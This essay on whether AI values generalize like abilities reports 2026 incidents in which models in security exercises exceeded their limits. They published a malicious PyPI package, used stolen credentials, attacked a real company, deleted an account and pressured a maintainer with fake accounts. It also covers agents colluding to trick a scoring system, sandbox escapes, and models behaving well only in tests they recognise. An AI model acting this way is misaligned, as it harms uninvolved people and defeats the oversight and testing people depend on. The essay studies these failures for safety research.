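In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret data. Each model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

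In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to trap its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

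Anthropic's value tests had given no warning of this. Before its release, Mythos 5 scored about as well on them as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had never tested behavior in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits, so the exercise was more like a new kind of arithmetic problem than a longer version of a familiar one.

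### Whether the models misread their situation

A model can fail to act on a value because it misreads the situation. A person who would never knowingly break into a real company might do so if they mistook it for part of a game, and this wouldn't mean they lacked concern for others. In July, Anthropic first gave an explanation of this kind, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

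Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as real. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps, treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

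That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, and the copies had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access. A model that has read those instructions has some reason to interpret odd signs as part of the exercise.

In replays, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, about 45% of the time. This suggests that misreading its situation was not the whole cause of its behavior. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way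 to upload the package instead.

The model also followed instructions less reliably the longer it had been working since the last one. When the researchers reminded it to leave other systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came just before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps after the reminder. A test that stated the limit and checked only the next action would have made the model look fairly obedient.

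Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. In replays, adding a record that showed an established business barely changed how often it acted against the company (67%, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. Permission clearly affected what the model did, but the model hardly ever checked whether it had any.

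An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need 13 stretches to be more likely than not to stop. A single good outcome can therefore mislead about whether a value holds in unfamiliar conditions, just as a network's best run on long sums can mislead about its arithmetic. The model stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, so misreading the situation explains more of its behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

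### Saying that an attack is wrong and attacking anyway

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

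Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it still attacked in every run with all 16. The model attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary also contained a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK".

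Five of the six other models in the comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would harm real people. For some, the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The models resemble the pupils who explained borrowing correctly and then got their subtractions wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to confirm this. If they are right, a model can score well on questions about what it should do and still not do it.

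The difficulty of a task only partly explains why models break rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards doing so, but Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* also quotes AISI's finding that agents sometimes broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

### What case reports leave out

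*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, into an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised shared message board. They worked out how to cheat on a security test, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheating. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of one model at a time can easily miss conduct that depends on agents working together.

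Case reports show that a failure is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. Four in 481 million would be a misleading failure rate, because only about 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and presumably far fewer put a model in a comparable position. There is also no control group of models that faced the same situation after different training.

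The published cases are also limited to incidents that someone noticed and decided to disclose, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the four. Outside investigators depend on the company for access. Those at OpenAI worked there for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of their report. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. But outsiders get few details of how a model was trained, and without these they can't tell which part of the training failed to generalize.

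### When a model recognises the test

Researchers can make the missing comparisons by simulating an incident, because they can then put many models in the same situation and change one thing at a time. But a model may detect that the situation is a simulation.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a model that always ranked a test as more test-like than a real conversation would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

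Being able to recognise a test is different from thinking about it unprompted, and a model can do either without changing its conduct. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings.

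Anthropic also looked for signs in the model's activations that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

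A test of values is supposed to sample the unfamiliar situations a model will meet in use. But if the model can tell tests from use, its good behaviour in the tests it recognises could come from either of two rules, "behave well" or "behave well in tests". Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. It will then misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave in 10% of comparable real situations, which is 20 times as often. Adding more tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

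A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may do things there that it wouldn't do to real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their output described the environment as fake, which it was. The incidents weaken this excuse, because they showed that a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation.

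A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't raise the same difficulty for arithmetic as it does for values. The small networks trained on addition received only digits and symbols, so nothing in their input distinguished a test from ordinary use, and the correct answer to a sum is the same in both. A large language model might recognise an arithmetic test and get sums wrong on purpose, but it can't get a long series of hard sums right without some way of working them out. It can, however, behave well in a test it recognises without having a value that will guide its behaviour elsewhere.

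It is still uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A test would still be usable if the model's suspicion did not affect its behaviour, so testers need to measure the effect separately for each model.

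### Improvement in newer models

Newer models do better in many of these tests. Anthropic ran eight models through a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits, and through simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
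|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell substantially. The security exercise shows much less progress, because Mythos 5 did unusually badly and the two newest models did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Anthropic warns that its automated tester tries to provoke misconduct, so these rates don't indicate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

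Later tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may have improved on Mythos 5 partly because it was better at recognising tests. If it had recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests, avoided all misconduct in those, and otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, it would have used outside material in about 22% of scenarios. Recognition at that rate therefore can't explain the whole fall to 3.1%. At a recognition rate of 96%, the figure would be 1.6%, so recognition could explain the whole fall.

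In AISI's replays, Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

There is better evidence that training can change how a model judges its situation. Anthropic had removed from Mythos 5's training some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of tasks that taught it to accept such limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both came from the same starting point, so comparing them isolates the effect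 of training better than comparing model generations does. The result agrees with the controlled experiments in which taught values spread to new settings, although these scenarios were also simulations that a model might have recognised.

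## The dispute over whether values generalize as abilities do

Newer models generally do better on tests of values, though not on every test. Some researchers doubt that this progress will continue as models become much more capable, because they think abilities carry over to new situations in a way that values don't. Others think values carry over more easily than abilities. The dispute matters for the evidence reading, which holds only if arithmetic and honesty generalize for some of the same reasons.

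### Why almost any data can teach arithmetic

A learner can pick up 2 + 2 = 4 from data that isn't about arithmetic, such as receipts, recipes, football scores or computer code. Even forged accounts can help, because a forger who wants to fool an auditor makes the totals correct. A learner that gets addition slightly wrong will keep seeing results that contradict its answers. But a system that prefers flattery to honesty can forecast the weather and balance accounts as well as an honest one, and nothing it observes will contradict its preference.

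A standard formula for rational choice makes the difference clearer. An ideal planner picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and V(o) is how much the planner values it. If P is wrong, the planner's predictions fail. If it gives rain a 10% chance on days when it rains half the time, it can notice and adjust. Changing V changes what the planner aims at, but doesn't make any prediction less accurate.

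Soares (2022) bases a forecast on this difference in *A central AI alignment problem*. He thinks many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, much as people adding up and sharing out bags of apples all rely on the same laws of arithmetic. Those ways of thinking serve almost any goal, so the goal remains a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pushes it towards what people want.

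Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to let its operators remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then its abilities suddenly extend to fields far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It can now work out that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, and it stops following its trained habits, just as people abandon mistaken sums once they understand arithmetic.

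His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced hunger and sexual desire in them, not a wish to have as many descendants as possible. When people became clever enough to understand natural selection, they still didn't make leaving more descendants their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

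This is only one example, and AI developers, unlike natural selection, can at least try to inspect what they produce and foresee problems like contraception. The forecast is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and admits that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps also seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn. Models have since gone from failing at 20-digit sums to producing research mathematics without a general collapse in their values. This is some evidence against a sudden break, but Soares could reply that no model has reached the level he had in mind.

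### A wrong logarithm and a wrong desire

In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Goodfire compares two faults that training might produce. One is a habit of starting every answer to a logarithm problem with a 2, because most answers in training happened to. The other is a desire to please people in ways that make them dependent.

The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, because 10^3.7 is about 5,000. A model with the bad habit might calculate the other digits correctly but write 2.7, and 10^2.7 is only about 500. If the model is designing a suspension bridge, it may then use a load ten times too small. When its simulated bridge fails in a storm, it looks for the cause, finds the error in the logarithm and learns not to rely on its first digit. It can learn this even if the trainers don't know the habit exists.

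Suppose that the people who rated the model's answers sometimes rewarded flattery, and the model came to want both to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices the second desire, its response depends on what it already wants. It might suppress that desire, decide that it doesn't care about niceness, or merge the two into a new trait. No external failure would show it which choice was wrong.

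The researcher finds the same contrast in people. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but gets in the way during a maths test, so people try to stay calm. Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of sexual desire, but few people see that as a fault in themselves to correct.

The example shows that values have to be corrected by something other than failed predictions, but it is less convincing as evidence that abilities correct themselves. The pupils who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger kept doing so because nothing they cared about depended on the answers. The model with the bad logarithm habit finds its mistake only because its goal is a bridge that stands and it checks the design.

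Values can also correct each other. A person who cares about honesty and notices a habit of flattering people can decide to stop, and a model with mostly good values might do the same. The Goodfire researcher accepts that a model could want the values its trainers intended, but points out that the trainers would first have to instil that desire well enough for it to dominate the model's other desires. Getting one desire right might be easier than getting dozens right, but the trainers would have no outside correction for that one either.

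Flawed training also seems to damage values more than abilities. A model trained on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, instead of weather records, would still become more knowledgeable. Rewarding the wrong conduct has no such benefit. Suppose raters prefer the sincere answer in 90% of cases and the flattering one in the other 10%. A model that is always sincere gives the answer they prefer 90% of the time, while a model that flatters only when they prefer flattery does so every time. Training will tend to favour the second model, although the raters would say they wanted the first.

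### New situations that the system creates

People express their values using concepts such as "human", "money" and "suffering". A scientist can drop a concept when it stops being useful, but a system that is supposed to protect humans can't drop "human" just because physics doesn't need it. If someone makes an imperfect copy of a person's mind on a computer, the system has to classify the copy as human or not.

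Some researchers therefore want to make value generalization an explicit skill. A system with this skill would notice when an old concept no longer fits, decide which features matter, and extend the concept roughly as people would. Deciding which features matter may be the hardest part. A selective description can make slavery sound like a loving household, and even a system that reasons perfectly from that description will reach the wrong conclusion. A method that solved this would probably improve the system's other abilities too, which makes the research risky.

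A capable system would also create many of the unfamiliar situations it has to handle. In arithmetic, the tester decides when to move from 20 digits to 50, but an AI that invents new technology changes its own options, sometimes faster than anyone can test its responses. People have also changed their own options through technology. A liking for high viewpoints probably helped their ancestors find food and spot danger, but now they can satisfy it indoors by climbing a mountain in a video game. A system that pursues a measurable goal also has a reason to look for ways to score well without doing what was intended, because those may be the easiest.

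Many alignment plans assume that a model that behaves well in cases people can check will also behave well in cases they can't. For example, researchers can train one model to explain another's activations using questions whose answers they know, but they hope to use it on questions they can't answer. Some alignment researchers regard this as "magic" out-of-distribution generalization. They want anyone proposing a plan to avoid such a step, show that the plan relies on less magic than rival plans, or test the step until people understand it well. This standard is sensible as long as it allows for testing. A ban on every unexplained step would have ruled out language models, whose training on predicting text carried over to many other tasks before anyone could explain why.

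### Reasons to expect values to carry further

The AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue the opposite, that alignment is likely to generalize further than abilities. One reason is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 9,991 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 97 by 103. Similarly, almost everyone can say that a virus that kills millions would be terrible, though hardly anyone could create one. If a system learns people's judgements, those judgements will cover many outcomes that it can't yet bring about.

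Millidge adds that children know what they want long before they can get it. Caution may also be easier with values, because a system that is unsure whether an action is acceptable can assume it isn't, or ask someone, whereas learning how the world works often requires taking risks. Another argument is that a language model has already learned much about human values from text, so later training only has to connect its conduct to what it knows. This might explain why rewarding good behaviour in health conversations also reduced cheating at programming.

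Some of these advantages shrink in harder cases. Anyone can check whether 97 and 103 are the factors by multiplying them, but a plan is harder to check because a skilled advocate can make a bad one look good. Caution helps only if the system recognises that it should be unsure, and Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was attacking real computers. Refusing to act can also do harm, such as when a patient needs urgent treatment.

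*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a more modest reason for optimism. Image classifiers make some mistakes that people wouldn't, but can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI system could behave safely in new situations even if its motives were a messy mix of strange drives. This seems right for many uses, but a system that could do great harm with a single mistake would have to be much more reliable.

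In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Patel interviewed Sutskever, who co-designed the Neural GPU, helped found OpenAI and now runs a company called SSI. Sutskever said that a system's abilities to learn and to pursue human values are both fragile, then asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" He also asked why people seem to generalize so much better and what would happen if AI did too, but called these questions "still unanswerable". He was suggesting a possible connection and did not claim that anyone had found one.

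If the suggestion is right, it could provide the link between arithmetic and values that the evidence reading needs, because a better way of learning from examples would improve both. But the Goodfire researcher thinks the main difficulty isn't that models misunderstand what trainers want. If raters reward flattery 10% of the time, a model that generalizes better may learn more precisely when to flatter. Better generalization would help most when the examples are right but too few, and much less when they reward the wrong thing.

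Sutskever also draws a different lesson from evolution. Nearly everyone cares about their standing among other people, although no sense organ can detect standing as it can a smell. He says he knows of no good explanation for how evolution achieved this. Patel suggests that an inherited drive to seek out successful partners can use whatever the rest of the brain has learned about success, so it still works in a society with jobs and exams. The history that Soares uses as a warning therefore includes a success as well. Evolution didn't produce a general wish for descendants, but it did produce a concern for standing that kept up with people's growing understanding of the world, even in situations no ancestor ever met.

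The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. If people review each new option before an AI acts on it, their judgement can keep up with its abilities, at least while they understand what it proposes. An AI that works alone for months and keeps discovering new options has to rely on its own values in cases nobody has considered. Optimism about today's supervised assistants therefore doesn't automatically apply to more independent systems.

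### Whether recent models have grasped what is good

In a public dialogue in 2026, the AI safety researchers Alfour and davidad debated whether language models already grasp what it means to be good or merely copy human values. According to davidad, leading models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He calls goodness a "natural abstraction", meaning a concept that different learners would all arrive at because it fits the world well. He describes the change as grokking, like the late jump in the network that learned addition modulo 113.

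From about 2016 to 2023, davidad thought game-playing systems such as AlphaZero showed that strategic ability can exist without morality. He still thinks it can, but he now believes the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. He also cites emergent misalignment as evidence that models generalize norms broadly. If bad conduct can spread from a few examples to unrelated situations, good conduct may be able to spread that way too.

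Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found any such concept. He thinks people reason fairly well about moral questions close to ordinary experience but badly about distant ones. Models give contradictory answers depending on the question's wording, and they often deceive their users. Good behaviour in conversation doesn't show what a model would do with a lot of power.

The dispute resembles the one about competence and performance in arithmetic. davidad agrees that models often deceive people, but blames this partly on adversarial instructions and on training that rewards cheating at programming. He compares a model with a student who has grasped differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. That student's mistakes follow a different pattern from those of a student who hasn't grasped it, and are more likely to disappear with practice. The same could be true of models,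 but the thesis needs to predict the pattern in advance.

There is little evidence so far. davidad says that he regained confidence by talking with models, and that question-and-answer tests can't capture the concept of the good at all. Alfour objects that long conversations with a model also change the person's sense of what is reasonable. Researchers could remove the circles from the modular addition network and watch accuracy fall to chance, but nobody has an equivalent test for a concept of the good.

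They also disagree about what a natural moral concept would look like. davidad compares it to the integral in calculus, which mathematicians defined precisely only long after they had solved simple cases such as the area of a circle. Alfour says that if the comparison holds, there should be whole classes of moral problems with accepted solutions. He would count it as progress if people settled some long-running disputes, such as those over abortion and prisons, or reliably solved coordination problems. davidad predicts that much of the confusion over classic moral dilemmas will dissolve by 2032, so the thesis can be partly tested then.

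### Moral concepts and number series

Philosophers had an earlier version of this debate. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell discusses the view that a word such as "cruel" combines a neutral description with an attitude of disapproval. On that view, someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell doubts that there is always such a description. A joke, a silence and a gift can all be cruel, and they may share nothing except what someone sensitive to cruelty notices in them.

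McDowell compares moral concepts with Wittgenstein's number series to argue that, even without a neutral rule, there can be a right answer about which new cases count as "the same". People who continue "add 2" correctly after 1000 also depend on shared human responses, he argues, and not on a rule that fixes every step in advance. If arithmetic can have right answers despite this dependence, the dependence doesn't by itself show that morality has none.

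Simon Blackburn's reply, "Rule-Following and Moral Realism", appeared in the same volume. Blackburn accepts that there may be no neutral description of all the things that provoke a shared moral reaction. But nobody can say in neutral terms what all funny things have in common either, which is to be expected if people are complicated and the word "funny" reflects their reactions. The lack of a neutral description therefore doesn't show that people are perceiving moral facts.

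The two philosophers disagree about what moral judgements are, but on either view, a definition that lists a value's neutral features will probably leave something out. Language models avoid this difficulty because they can learn how people use "cruel" from millions of examples. McDowell thinks that an outsider would at least have to see the point of the insiders' reactions to use such a word correctly in new cases. A model that predicted those uses well might have some grasp of that point, but it would not necessarily share the insiders' disapproval.

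The comparison with arithmetic is also less reassuring than it seems, because agreement is a less reliable check on moral judgments. When adding 2, practically everyone continues 1000 with 1002, so agreement can be used to check answers. On moral questions a minority is sometimes right, as the early opponents of slavery were. A system that always extended moral concepts as most people did would have made the majority's mistake about slavery.

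### Principles that agree until the population changes

Moral principles can be rival rules too. Suppose one system tries to maximise people's total wellbeing and another their average wellbeing. The two quantities are related by

total = number of people × average.

As long as the number of people stays the same, anything that raises the total also raises the average, so the systems make identical choices about, for example, which hospital treatment to fund or how to share out food. Even a million training examples of this kind could not show which principle a system had learned.

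Suppose both systems then plan a settlement on another planet. One plan creates a million people with an average wellbeing of 10, for a total of 10 million. Another creates three million with an average of 4, for a total of 12 million. The first system chooses the larger settlement, and the second chooses the smaller.

A sum such as 241 + 320 has one right answer, so a wrong answer can reveal a rival rule, but philosophers disagree about which settlement is better. Maximising total wellbeing can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising average wellbeing can count against adding happy people merely because others are happier. Some philosophers reject both principles, but their alternatives also have awkward consequences.

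Conflicts like this are common because people mostly test moral principles on ordinary cases and discard the principles that give terrible answers, so those that remain tend to agree on such cases. Quantities such as total and average wellbeing also rise and fall together in everyday choices, but a powerful system could change one without the other.

Alfour and davidad had a disagreement of this kind over abortion. For davidad, much depends on whether a fetus could survive outside the womb, so better incubation technology changes the moral question. Alfour doubts that viability is the right dividing line, since most babies couldn't survive without their parents either, and isn't sure that being able to incubate a three-month fetus would change much. Better data about fetuses or machines wouldn't settle their disagreement. A tester who can't mark one answer correct can still check whether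 a system recognises the disagreement and consults people before doing something irreversible.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Knowing what people value is an ability, and experience can correct mistakes about it. If a model wrongly predicts that a customer will enjoy flattery, the customer's complaint can correct it. The argument that nothing outside an agent corrects its values therefore doesn't apply to its knowledge of other people's values. It does apply to what the agent wants. A successful con artist understands trust, loyalty and fear very well, but has no need to become honest after learning that a victim values honesty. This distinction doesn't weaken Soares's argument, because he expects models to answer moral questions well and worries about what they will pursue.

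Most of the optimists' arguments are only partly convincing. Judging is easier than doing, which is a good reason to expect a model to know which outcomes people would reject, but not to expect it to avoid them. Children do care about what they want for themselves, but parents know that this is different from wanting what their parents want. The argument that training only has to connect conduct to existing knowledge does address caring. It succeeds if training makes the right connection, but that is the point in dispute. Even if davidad is right that models have grasped a concept of the good, they would also have to act on it, and he says they don't yet do so reliably.

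Experiments suggest that models can know what is right without caring about it. In OpenAI's midtraining study, stories about good AIs affected multiple-choice answers more than actions. Mythos 5 attacked in replays even when it said an attack would be harmful.

Optimists can still point out that today's models usually follow people's instructions as well as understand them. A model that helps millions of people as they intended is acting on what they want as well as understanding it, whatever its inner life is like. But that evidence comes mostly from situations where training also rewarded helping, and models may behave well in tests because they recognise them. Cases would be more informative if the model knew what people wanted, could get a better score by doing something else, and had no sign that anyone was checking.
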